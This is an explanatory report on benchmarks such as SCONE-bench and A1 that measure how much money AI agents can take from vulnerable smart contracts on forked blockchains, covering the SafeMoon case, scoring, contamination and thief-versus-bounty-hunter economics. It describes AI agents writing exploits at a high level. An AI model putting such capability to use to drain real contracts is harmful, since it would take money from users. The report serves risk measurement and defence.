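# Smart contract exploitation benchmarks and what they show about economic harm by AI agents

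## What smart contracts are and how a theft can be simulated

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves digital money by fixed rules, with no person in between. A smart contract exploitation benchmark tests how much money an AI agent can take out of such contracts. The agent works on a private copy of the blockchain, so nobody loses anything, and its score is the amount it would have stolen. Several research groups published benchmarks of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Most measures of an AI system's hacking ability are success rates, which are hard to translate into harm. A score in dollars may be easier to translate, but that depends on how blockchains work and how closely a theft on a copy resembles a real one.

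The tests measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to steal (capability). Claims about what an agent tends to do when left to choose (propensity) need separate evidence.

### Ledgers, tokens and contracts

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies, usually with no central authority. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a ledger of signed transactions grouped into blocks. Each block is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so changes to old entries are evident, and they become harder to make as more blocks are added. Most public blockchains have a native token, the currency in which users pay transaction fees, such as ether on Ethereum or BNB on Binance Smart Chain. People can also issue other tokens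 by writing a contract for them. Users appear on the ledger as addresses, without names.

A smart contract has an address and a balance. Ethereum's developer guide *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which always dispenses the snack when given the right money and selection. The comparison also applies to security, because a vending machine has no clerk who might notice a customer behaving oddly. Exchanges, lending services and similar businesses that run on smart contracts are known as decentralized finance, or DeFi, and they manage tens of billions of dollars.

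The code is public because all the nodes that run a contract must reach the same result, and they need the program to do so. They need only the machine-readable form, called bytecode. Developers can choose whether to publish the readable source code, and they had done so for 79% of the past thefts collected in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). For the other 21%, an attacker or an agent has to work from a rough reconstruction of the source code.

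The contract also controls its money directly. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that ordinary money passes through banks, which can halt a payment or freeze an account, and that blockchains are designed without such an intermediary. If a sequence of calls satisfies the program's rules, the money moves, even if the programmer never intended to allow it.

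Nobody can edit a smart contract's code once it is on the chain, so a developer who finds a flaw cannot patch it as they would ordinary software, as *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) explains. Developers usually get around this with a proxy. Trail of Bits' *Differential fuzz testing upgradeable smart contracts with Diffusc* (2023) describes how one contract keeps the balances and stores the address of a second contract, which contains the working logic. The owner can later replace that address with a new one. Upgrades also create problems, and *The Dark Side of Upgrades* counts 31,407 issues connected with them.

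The ledger itself is not strictly permanent either. In 2016 an attacker took $50 million in ether from a contract called the DAO, and a clear majority of ether holders voted to move to a new version of the blockchain that returned the money. This was a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's rules that splits it in two. Benchmark designers, however, use "fork" to mean a private copy of a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, on which transactions have no real effect.

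### Pools, prices and the SafeMoon theft

Many of the thefts in the benchmarks involve a decentralized exchange, where people swap one token for another through a contract, with no broker and no list of buyers and sellers. BIS's *Trading in the DeFi era* (2021), from the Bank for International Settlements, explains the mechanism. Some users deposit two kinds of token in a shared reserve, the liquidity pool, and earn fees for doing so. Others trade against the reserve at a price that the contract works out from the quantities in it. A popular rule keeps the product of the two quantities constant:

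amount of token X × amount of token Y = constant

Suppose a pool holds 4 ether and 1,000 units of Tether, a token that tracks the US dollar. The constant is 4,000 and the going price is 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 Tether per ether. A trader who takes out 1 ether leaves 3, so the pool must end up with 4,000 ÷ 3 = 1,333 Tether, and the trader pays 333 (ignoring fees). This is more than 250 because large purchases raise the price for the buyer. The price depends on the quantities in the pool, regardless of why they change, so if 2 of the original 4 ether vanished, the quoted price would double to 500 even though no one had paid anything in.

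On 28 March 2023, an attacker took about $8.6 million from the liquidity pool of SafeMoon, a token on Binance Smart Chain. The token's contract had a function for destroying ("burning") tokens that did not check who was calling it, so anyone could destroy the pool's tokens, which raised the token's price, and then sell other tokens to the pool at the higher price.

Huang and colleagues use a figure of $8.6 million for the loss, while Trail of Bits, a security firm, puts it at $8.9 million. Exchange rates may explain the difference. The error was introduced by an upgrade, a mechanism meant to let developers fix errors. According to its *Post Mortem*, CertiK, another security firm, had published an audit of SafeMoon in May 2021, but the flaw was outside the audit's scope.

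### Running a theft on a fork

Such a theft can be repeated because contracts are deterministic. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every node computes the same result when given the same starting state and the same sequence of transactions. Because all the nodes have to agree on the outcome of every transaction, a contract cannot fetch a web page or consult anything else outside the ledger, and outside information has to come in as part of a transaction. A fork therefore behaves as the real chain would have at that moment, with the real balances and pools.

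SCONE-bench (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025), one of the main tests, uses this property. Its software copies a blockchain at a chosen block and gives the agent the target contract's source code. The agent has an hour to study the contract and write an exploit, a sequence of transactions that uses a flaw to take money. The software then runs the exploit on the copy and compares the agent's balance before and after. A gain of at least 0.1 of the blockchain's native token counts as a success, a threshold that excludes trivial trading gains. The researchers convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the historical theft.

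Counting in native tokens is sensible because a thief can easily end up with a large amount of an obscure token that has a high quoted price but no buyers. Here the agent has to sell what it stole into the forked pools, and the price falls as it sells, much as it would have in reality. The agent's starting balance of a million native tokens, a very large sum, is less realistic. But real attackers can often borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction, so this advantage probably matters less than it seems to.

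Exploiting the same flaw can yield millions of dollars or nothing, depending on how much money the contract holds. The total stolen across many contracts therefore reflects both the agent's skill and the balances of the contracts in the test.

### Ordinary software has no balance to read

Flaws in most software have no such price. Xiao and colleagues note that valuing one takes speculative modelling of who uses the program, what an attack would lead to and what the repair would cost. The best-known attempt to price them in dollars is *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which covers 25 real software systems and 40 flaws. Organisations had paid outside researchers a reward, or bug bounty, of between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw, and *BountyBench* uses that reward as the price.

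The benchmark has three kinds of task. In Detect, the agent must find a flaw with no hint of where it is and show that an attack works. The evaluator accepts the attack if it succeeds on the current version and fails on a version with one of the known flaws repaired, or if it visibly breaks the running system. In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and must attack it. In Patch, the agent must repair the flaw. With up to three attempts per task, the highest scores among eight agents were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. These early-2025 models have long since been overtaken, and the scores matter less here than the use of dollar values to measure success. The agents' Detect successes added up to $9,700 and their Patch successes to $69,508. Both totals cover all eight agents, so a flaw that several agents repaired counts several times.

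Zhang and colleagues give no dollar values for Exploit, writing that the potential harm from attacks is "harder to quantify". In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, for example, any user could delete another customer's project. The damage would depend on what was in the project and whether anyone had a backup. A bounty is what an organisation will pay to hear about a problem, and it may be far above or far below what an attacker could gain or a victim lose. For SafeMoon's pool, however, a program can look up those gains and losses.

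### Past thefts and the five kinds of flaw

Most of the historical cases in these tests come from DeFiHackLabs, a public archive of past smart contract thefts in reproducible form. OWASP's *DeFi Hack Labs*, an entry in the security organisation's directory of vulnerable applications, credits the archive to an author called SunSec. The archive held 690 reproductions when Huang and colleagues drew on it for their 541 cases, and SCONE-bench's 405 contracts also come from it. The two benchmarks are therefore not fully independent. They also share a selection effect, because they include only contracts that are known to have been robbed.

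Huang and colleagues sort their cases by root cause, meaning what is wrong in the code, whatever technique the thief used.

| Root cause | In plain words | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | The contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is wrong. | 32% |
| Price manipulation | The contract relies on a price that an attacker can briefly distort. | 23% |
| Access control | Anyone can use a function meant only for the owner or another privileged party, or the contract has a deliberate back door. | 18% |
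| Input validation | The contract accepts whatever values a caller supplies without checking them. | 17% |
| Reentrancy | The contract calls another program before it has finished updating its records, and that program calls back in while they are out of date. | 9% |

The categories seem to overlap and require some judgment, though the researchers describe them as mutually exclusive and objective. They classify the SafeMoon flaw as input validation, while CertiK classifies it as access control, and both labels fit the definitions above. The researchers also checked annotations drafted by an AI model by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the flaw's type or location, some of which involved the unclear boundary between price manipulation and accounting error. These ambiguities affect any score for naming the flaw correctly, but not a score calculated from a balance.

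### Reading the scores

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action such as running a command, reading the result, and choosing the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Peng and colleagues ran the same models in different scaffolds and found that an open-source scaffold scored 1.7 to 5 percentage points higher than the model makers' own in five of six comparisons.

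Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Best@N means the best result out of N attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The same agent can therefore look much stronger on Best@8 than on Best@1. Best@8 may well be more relevant to theft, since a thief needs only one success, but the thief pays for all eight attempts.

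Simulated revenue is the value an exploit takes on a forked copy of the blockchain, before any costs. Profit is that revenue minus the cost of the search, including the runs that found nothing. Xiao and colleagues say their benchmark of past thefts cannot be used to calculate profit, because they had already picked out the vulnerable contracts. A real attacker would also have to pay to search the sound ones.

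An agent that reproduces a past theft may be recalling the solution rather than working it out. Big DeFi thefts attract detailed public write-ups, and DeFiHackLabs publishes working reproductions, so a model may have read the solution to a 2022 theft many times in its training data. The presence of a test's answers, or accounts of them, in that data is called contamination. The standard remedy is to count only thefts that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Peng and colleagues went further and assembled 22 incidents that all happened after mid-February 2026, around or after the release of the newest models they tested.

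It is unclear how much contamination inflates scores. Huang and colleagues compared thefts before 2025 with the 86 from 2025 onwards. Scores for identifying the flaw were 12 to 16 points lower on the later cases, while scores for exploiting and repairing it were only 2 to 6 points lower. They suggest that having read about an incident helps more with naming a flaw than with writing new code. This is plausible, but the later thefts might also be harder. They also treat all the 2025 thefts as falling after every tested model's cutoff, which is questionable. Xiao and colleagues give a cutoff of June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than both Claude models that Huang and colleagues compared. Some of the supposedly unseen cases were probably in the training data, so the true gap could be wider.

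### What the tests leave out

Much cryptocurrency theft involves no flaw in a contract. A thief can obtain the private key to an address, the secret number that authorises its transactions, and spend the funds there, or can persuade a victim to send money or sign something harmful. Xiao and colleagues deliberately excluded both kinds of theft. Three language models judged whether each incident was in scope, and people settled the disagreements. An agent's ability to steal keys or deceive people could add to the harm, but tests on a fork don't measure it. Huang and colleagues note that nearly all their cases fit into a single transaction, which excludes slower attacks such as taking over a project's voting system.

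A fork also leaves out rival thieves, which makes theft look easier than it is. On a live blockchain, pending transactions are visible before they take effect, and automated traders watch for profitable ones and try to get in ahead of them, a practice called front-running. *United States returns over $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2025) describes how this happened at SafeMoon in 2023. A bot spotted the exploiter's pending transaction, caused it to fail and took the money itself. Its operator then contacted SafeMoon, claimed to have prevented an attack, and bargained to keep 20 percent. An agent that reproduces this theft on a fork is credited with about $8.6 million, although the original exploiter got nothing from that transaction.

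The tests also stop when the balance rises, so they do not cover laundering. Marino and Juels say that most of the remaining control over cryptocurrency is at the points where people exchange it for ordinary money, because many exchanges must verify their customers' identities. But thieves can, they add, use lax exchanges or mixing services that obscure where funds came from. In May 2023 the FBI seized roughly half of the SafeMoon bot operator's 20 percent, $680,467.92 and about 481 BNB, from accounts at the exchange OKX. As of June 2025 investigators had identified neither the operator nor the original exploiter.

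## A1: an early exploit-writing agent and its break-even calculation

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, an agent that looks for flaws in smart contracts and writes working exploits for them. Gervais and Zhou ran A1 in June and July 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The models they used are far behind current ones, so A1's success rates are mostly useful as a baseline for later benchmarks. Their economic argument is still more useful. They calculate that thieves can profit from flaws worth a tenth of what honest researchers with the same tools need to make money.

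### How A1 works

Language models that only read code tend to report many flaws that do not exist. A1 avoids this by running every exploit it proposes. The agent starts with the address of a contract and a moment in the blockchain's history. It reads the source code, the settings the developer chose at launch and the contract's state at that moment, then writes an exploit and runs it on a fork. It learns whether the exploit made money, what each step did and why any step failed. The agent uses this feedback to revise the exploit and can run up to five versions.

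Gervais and Zhou count a run as a success only if the attacker ends with more of the blockchain's native token than before. This rules out false alarms, because a flaw that doesn't exist can't yield a profit. It also leaves out real flaws that let someone damage a contract without gaining anything. The rule sets no minimum profit, and five of A1's 26 successes brought in close to nothing. Gervais and Zhou kept them after checking by hand that each was related to the right flaw. SCONE-bench's later threshold of 0.1 native tokens would have excluded all five.

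The test makes theft easier in several ways than it would be in practice. A1 is told which contract to attack, and every contract in the test has a flaw. It starts with 100,000 ether, though a real attacker could get some of the same advantage by borrowing. It works only on contracts with published source code. The test also assumes a model that is always available and has no content restrictions, whereas commercial models sometimes refuse to write exploits. On the other hand, A1 gets only five executions, and Gervais and Zhou did not design it to take as much money as possible.

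### Success rates

The test covered 36 past thefts on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice on each theft. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. They put the cost per attempt at $0.01 to $3.59, depending on the model.

| Model | Successful runs (of 72) | Thefts reproduced at least once (of 36) | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro | 54.2% | 23 | $3.59 |
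| OpenAI o3 | 43.1% | 19 | $0.35 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 12 | $0.56 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 18.1% | 8 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | 10 | $0.10 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 8 | $0.03 |

Together, the models reproduced 26 of the 36 thefts. The percentages in the table correspond to 124 successful runs, or 29% of the total, but Gervais and Zhou give an overall rate of 16.8% when discussing costs. They also report a success rate of 88.5% for o3-pro, which is 23 of the 26 thefts that at least one model reproduced. With two runs at each theft, o3-pro reproduced 64% of all 36.

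Running the exploits and revising them made a large difference. o3-pro succeeded on its first version in 13.9% of runs, within two versions in 37.5%, and within five in 54.2%. Averaged over the six models, the second version added 9.7 percentage points to the success rate and the fifth added only 2.8. Allowing more than five versions would probably have helped somewhat, with diminishing returns.

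All of these were known thefts. Zhou told The Register that A1 had found no zero-days, or previously unreported flaws (*At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI*, 2025). The first draft of the paper mentioned plans to publish A1's code, but Zhou said they had removed this because they were unsure it was the right move "given how powerful A1 is".

### Comparison with fuzzers

Before language models, the main automated way to find such flaws was fuzzing, in which a program tries huge numbers of inputs and checks whether anything goes wrong. *Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VERITE, a fuzzer that looks for flows of money in the attacker's favour and then adjusts the exploit to increase the profit. In tests on 61 past thefts, VERITE exploited 29 and took more than $18 million, while an older fuzzer, ItyFuzz, exploited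 nine and took about $100,000.

A1's best-known score comes from 27 of these cases. A1 reproduced 17 (62.96%), against 10 (37.03%) for ItyFuzz. But Gervais and Zhou took the 27 from the thefts that VERITE had already reproduced, so VERITE scores 100% on this set by construction, and the set doesn't show how A1 would have done on cases VERITE failed to reproduce. A theft also counts as reproduced if any of twelve runs by six models succeeded, and four of the 17 are among the cases with almost no revenue. Without those four, A1 would score 13 out of 27, or 48%.

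The other nine thefts came from outside the VERITE set, and A1 reproduced all of them. They may have been easier, or they may have been selected in a way that favoured the kinds of flaw A1 handles well. Either way, the overall result of 26 out of 36 depends on how many cases came from each group.

A1 and fuzzing seem to have different strengths. A1 did well on access control and general logic errors. One theft required two addresses acting together, and A1 worked this out without special instructions. A fuzzer would find it only by trying a great many combinations. A1 did much worse on accounting flaws in a token and its liquidity pool, where the exploit often depends on an exact amount or order of steps. Most of the ten thefts on which every model failed were of this kind. A fuzzer can search systematically for the right number, and Gervais and Zhou suggest combining the two approaches.

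### The $9.33 million total

A1's simulated revenue, taking the best run for each case, was $9.33 million. Uranium, which lost money to an arithmetic error in April 2021, accounted for $8.59 million (92%) of this. The other 25 cases added up to about $736,000, including $299,000 from ShadowFi. The median across all 26 was roughly $6,300. Uranium also dominates VERITE's total, making up $17.0 million of the $18 million.

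Uranium is also one of the cases where the models may have remembered the answer. Gervais and Zhou took eight older contracts that at least one model had exploited on the first try, deleted all the functions, and asked the models to name the flaw. This left the models little to reason from, yet o3-pro, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified Uranium's flaw with confidence. For four of the eight contracts, no model identified the flaw, even as an educated guess, and for a fifth the best answer was an educated guess. Gervais and Zhou conclude that memorisation was limited to a few high-profile cases. That is fair as a count of cases, but Uranium alone accounts for nearly all of the dollar total.

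The A1 paper also argues that a model reciting a known exploit would not need several attempts to get it working. This is weaker evidence, because a model could remember a contract's flaw and still need a few tries to write code that runs. The five thefts that the paper places after o3-pro's knowledge cutoff are better evidence that A1 can work out something new, though two of them date from June 2024, the month of the cutoff. Together the five brought in about $120,000, or 1.3% of the total.

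A dollar total can also understate how much a more determined attacker could have stolen with the same flaws. A1 reproduced the SafeMoon theft but took only about $10,300, and VERITE took a similar amount, while the historical loss was around $8.6 million. On Uranium, A1 took $8.59 million, compared with a historical loss of $40.8 million.

### How delay affects the result

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how often A1 would finish before the historical theft. To find out how long each flaw had been open to attack, they replayed a successful exploit at different points in the blockchain's history to see when it first worked. This gave usable results for 19 thefts. They then drew pairs of running times and attack windows at random, subtracted a delay for the time before anyone starts the scan, and counted how often A1 finished in time.

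Their headline result is a chance of 85.9% to 88.8% with no delay, falling to between 5.9% and 21.0% after a week. The two ranges measure different things. The first is only the chance that A1 finishes in time, whether or not it produces a working exploit. The second also takes into account how often the model succeeds. Measured in the second way throughout, the chance falls as follows:

| Delay before the scan | o3-pro | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
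|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| 1 hour | 45.3% | 35.8% | 12.7% |
| 1 day | 27.0% | 21.5% | 8.5%–7.6% |
| 7 days | 21.0% | 16.6% | 5.9% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one-day row gives the chance after 12 hours and then after 24.

A week's delay therefore cuts A1's chances by a little more than half, which is serious but much smaller than a fall from 86% to 21%. Leaving aside the models' success rates, the chance of being in time drops from nearly 90% to about 39%, and most of that drop happens on the first day. Gervais and Zhou write that half of the flaws were open for more than 24 days, but then at least half would still have been open after a week. Their simulation fits a median of 24 hours much better.

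The model's speed matters less than the delay. o3-pro took 34 minutes on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash about six, while more than four-fifths of the flaws were open for over an hour. Thieves relied on older methods when these flaws were open, and Gervais and Zhou assume here that only defenders have A1. If thieves used similar agents, they would presumably attack sooner, and a day's delay would matter more.

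### The break-even calculation

For the case where both sides have A1, Gervais and Zhou use a simple model. One contract in 1,000 has a flaw that A1 can exploit, and scanning a contract costs $3. A thief and a bounty hunter (a researcher working for bug bounties) scan the same contracts, and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. The thief takes everything the exploit yields. The bounty hunter gets 10% of that amount. Their expected profits per scan are:

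thief: 1/1,000 × 1/2 × value of the exploit − $3

bounty hunter: 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 10% × value of the exploit − $3

The thief breaks even when the average exploit is worth $6,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $6,000 = $3. The bounty hunter receives only a tenth of the exploit's value, so the average exploit must be worth $60,000. Gervais and Zhou add that the winner can spend the proceeds on more scans, so the gap may widen over time. A $100,000 exploit pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

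The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty. The cost of a scan, the share of vulnerable contracts and the odds of winning the race are the same for both sides, so they cancel out of the ratio. Changing the bounty changes the gap in proportion:

| Bounty as a share of the exploit's value | Bounty hunter's break-even | Gap with the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120,000 | 20 times |
| 10% | $60,000 | 10 times |
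| 20% | $30,000 | 5 times |
| 50% | $12,000 | 2 times |
| 100% | $6,000 | none |

The thief's side of the ratio is also questionable, because it assumes that the thief keeps the full value of an exploit, with nothing lost to rival bots, laundering or the risk of prison. A thief who kept only half would need exploits worth $12,000 to break even, and the gap would shrink to a factor of five.

The gap also applies only to defenders who work for a bounty. A project that scans its own contract protects all the money in it, so its break-even is the same $6,000 as the thief's. If it scans before launch, it isn't competing with anyone to find the flaw first, and the figure drops to $3,000. Zhou told The Register that project teams should use tools like A1 themselves because rewards for outsiders are "often capped at 10 percent". So the calculation is a good argument against relying on bounty hunters,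 but it doesn't show that AI agents favour attackers in general. Projects would still have to run the scans and act on the results, and unmaintained contracts have nobody to do that.

### How solid the $6,000 figure is

The $6,000 threshold is much less robust than the ratio. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as the high end of o3-pro's costs, although its average in their own test was $3.59. Even that average is too low for a real search, because it includes runs that stopped early after succeeding. In the model, 999 out of 1,000 scans are of contracts with nothing to find, and those scans use all five attempts. o3-pro's average costs for five attempts add up to $5.16, which raises the thief's break-even to about $10,300. The model also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw, but o3-pro failed in almost half of its runs. If both sides miss the same flaws, which seems likely when they use the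 same AI model, the threshold rises to about $19,000.

Cheaper models lower the break-even. o3 succeeded almost as often as o3-pro at about a tenth of the price, and its break-even is about $2,000 after the same corrections. Prices have also changed since then. GPT-5's later search of 2,849 contracts cost $1.22 per contract, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet.

The share of vulnerable contracts matters more than any of these factors. If one contract in 10,000 is vulnerable, the original thresholds become $60,000 for the thief and $600,000 for the bounty hunter. At one in 100,000, they become $600,000 and $6 million. A test made up entirely of contracts with known flaws can't show which rate is realistic.

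The average value of an exploit is also uncertain because it depends heavily on rare large thefts. A1's 26 successes averaged about $359,000. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, that is enough for both a thief and a bounty hunter to at least break even. Without the Uranium exploit, the average falls to about $29,400, which is enough only for the thief.

Gervais and Zhou limit this effect in a separate calculation that caps revenue at $20,000 per exploit and includes the effect of delay. They write that o3-pro stays profitable when one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, even after a 30-day delay, and Zhou told The Register the same. Their formula does not seem to support this. After only seven days, o3-pro's chance of success is 21.0%, so the expected revenue per contract is at most 1/1,000 × 21.0% × $20,000 = $4.20, while the cost is at least $6 ($3 for the model and $3 in overheads). The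 caption to their chart instead gives six vulnerable contracts in 1,000 as the condition for profit at 30 days, which fits the formula better.

### Later exploit-writing agents

Two later projects measured a narrower skill, writing an exploit for a flaw that someone has already found. *PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, gave an agent auditors' written descriptions of 23 real flaws. Across three models, 50 runs produced an exploit that worked as a program, and 32 of those exploits were correct when checked against the developers' own repairs. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) tested KASS, a system of three cooperating agents that starts with the type and location of the flaw. It reported that KASS succeeded on 94% of 104 small contracts and on 9 of 11 contracts from public vulnerability records. When both used the model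 DeepSeek-V3.2, KASS succeeded on 85% of the small contracts and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code on 20%, so the scaffold made a very large difference. Neither project tested whether agents could find the flaws, which A1 had to do itself.

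## SCONE-bench: counting stolen dollars on past thefts

SCONE-bench draws on 405 thefts, but two contracts account for 92% of its best-known total. A1's test was similarly concentrated, with one theft out of 36 accounting for 92% of the money. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built SCONE-bench in late 2025 through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Xiao and colleagues argue that policymakers, engineers and the public can understand the risk better from a total in dollars than from a success rate. They also describe their total as a lower bound on the harm that AI agents could do. Counting dollars does measure something that success rates don't, but the growth rate and the lower-bound claim are both weaker than they sound.

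### What the agent gets

Thieves robbed all 405 contracts between 2020 and 2025, on Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base, a newer blockchain that runs the same kind of contract. Besides the source code, the agent gets the contract's balances and settings, and information about where its tokens trade. It has a command line, a file editor and a tool that finds the best route for swapping one token for another. The swap tool probably has a noticeable effect on the score, because the score depends on what the agent can get for the tokens it steals. The agent has an hour on the fork and can test any number of exploit drafts in that time, whereas A1 could test only five. As in A1's test, the agent is told which contract to attack.

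Xiao and colleagues published the set of contracts, and Anthropic released the software for running the test in May 2026. They acknowledge that this could help thieves, but argue that thieves already have strong financial reasons to build such tools and that developers can use the benchmark's agent to check a contract before launch. A1's creators, by contrast, withheld their code.

### From $550 million to $4.6 million

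Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on every contract and counted each model's best result from up to eight attempts (Best@8), so the combined result for the full set takes the best of up to 80 attempts per contract. To limit contamination, they give separate results for thefts after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they put at 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the other models.

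| Thefts | Models | Contracts exploited | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | All ten together | 207 of 405 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| After 1 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together | 19 of 34 (56%) | Up to $4.6 million |
| After 1 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 13 of 20 (65%) | $3.7 million |

The later thefts make up 9% of the successes but less than 1% of the dollars, so nearly all of the $550.1 million comes from thefts that at least some of the models could have read about. If the models had relied mainly on memory, their success rate should have dropped on the later thefts, but it was slightly higher. That could be because the later contracts were easier, but Huang and colleagues also found only a small drop in exploitation scores on recent cases in CyberChainBench.

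Early press reports give different figures for Opus 4.5 than Anthropic's page does now. Gizmodo reported that the model had exploited half of the 34 later contracts, a set size CyberInsider also gives, for roughly $4.5 million, based on a cutoff of March 2025. Anthropic's page now uses a June cutoff, which leaves 20 contracts and lowers the total to $3.7 million. If both versions describe the same runs, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June but only four of the 14 robbed in the three months before. Any accounts of the earlier thefts in its training data don't seem to have helped much.

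These samples are all small, so a score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

### What dollars capture

The best argument for counting dollars comes from a token called FPC. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited its flaw, so they score the same by success rate, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. GPT-5 stopped too early, while Opus 4.5 kept looking for everything the flaw exposed. Opus 4.5 tended to drain every liquidity pool that listed a vulnerable token, where a weaker agent might drain one, and to look for other tokens with the same flaw.

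This difference in ability is real and matters to victims. A success rate also counts the minimum gain of 0.1 native tokens as a full success, though that amount is trivial next to $3.5 million. Xiao and colleagues add that attackers care about how much they can take and have no reason to care how many flaws they exploit or how difficult those flaws are.

### Two contracts make up 92% of the total

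However, most of the variation in the dollar total has little to do with skill. Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million: FPC and WebKeyDAO, which a thief robbed in March 2025 by exploiting badly chosen settings. Without them, the total is about $370,000 from 17 contracts, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5's total depends even more on a single contract. The WebKeyDAO theft happened before the model's cutoff, so $3.5 million of its $3.7 million must have come from FPC, leaving around $200,000 for its other 12 successes.

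FPC is therefore the best example of what the dollar metric captures and also the main reason to distrust the total. If Opus 4.5 had stopped where GPT-5 did on this one token, the three models' combined total would have been about $2.2 million, less than half the published figure, but their success rate would not have changed.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the revenue. They also checked whether the more valuable thefts involved more complex code, using 48 contracts robbed after the start of 2025. The correlations between the value of a theft and the contract's length, the number of branches in its logic and several other measures of complexity ranged from −0.02 to −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time between a contract's launch and the theft was no better a predictor. Resupply, for example, lost $9.6 million within about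 two and a half hours of launch. The researchers conclude that revenue depends mainly on how much money a contract held at the time of the theft.

Complexity is only a rough proxy for how hard a flaw is to find, since a short contract can contain a subtle error. Still, the finding limits what we can infer from a larger total. A model that steals ten times as much as its predecessor may be much better at theft, or it may have exploited one more contract that happened to hold a lot of money.

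One alternative would be to divide what the agent took by what the historical thief took. This would preserve the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on FPC without giving rich contracts so much weight. It would also distinguish A1's result at Uranium, where it took about 21% of the historical loss, from its result at SafeMoon, where it took 0.1%. Both currently count as successes.

### The 2026 rerun

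Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test on 12 thefts from DeFiHackLabs reported after 1 January 2026. They tested Anthropic models from the previous year, again at Best@8. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, exploited all 12 contracts for $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Only Mythos Preview exploited the contract of a project called Makina, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited that of another project, Truebit.

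The two headline totals, $4.6 million and $35 million six months later, come from different contracts, so they are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview took an average of $2.9 million per contract in 2026, compared with $240,000 for each of the 19 successes in 2025. A better model explains some of this difference, but the 2026 contracts probably also held much more money. At the 2025 average, all 12 of them would have yielded only $2.9 million in total.

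Truebit's share of the $35 million could be large, but Cheng and colleagues give no amounts for individual contracts. They say Mythos Preview led the other models largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract, which suggests that the contracts the others missed held a lot of money. The benchmark's software and data are now public, so someone with access to a capable model could calculate each contract's share.

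*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, avoids the dollar problem by using SCONE-bench success rates, which it combines with about fifteen other sets of scores in an index of hacking ability. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and Epoch AI lists SCONE-bench among the tests responsible for much of the jump. But most of the older models' rates come from the full set of 405 thefts, while Mythos Preview's 100% comes from the 12 new ones. The two sets may not be equally hard, and with only 12 contracts, a model that succeeds on 78% of such contracts would still exploit all of them about one time in 20. The index includes enough other tests that its main conclusion probably holds, but SCONE-bench supports that conclusion less than it appears to.

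### What a doubling time means here

Xiao and colleagues found that revenue on the 2025 thefts doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year. They credit improvements in using tools, recovering from errors and carrying out long tasks. They also say that over the year, agents went from exploiting 2% of the later contracts to 56%, and from $5,000 to $4.6 million. These endpoints allow a rough check:

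doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

For the dollar totals, this gives 12 ÷ log₂(920), or 1.2 months, close to the published figure. The answer changes with the measure:

| Measure | Start of the year | End of the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 1.2 months |
| Revenue without FPC and WebKeyDAO | $5,000 | about $370,000 | 1.9 months |
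| Share of contracts exploited | 2% | 56% | 2.5 months |

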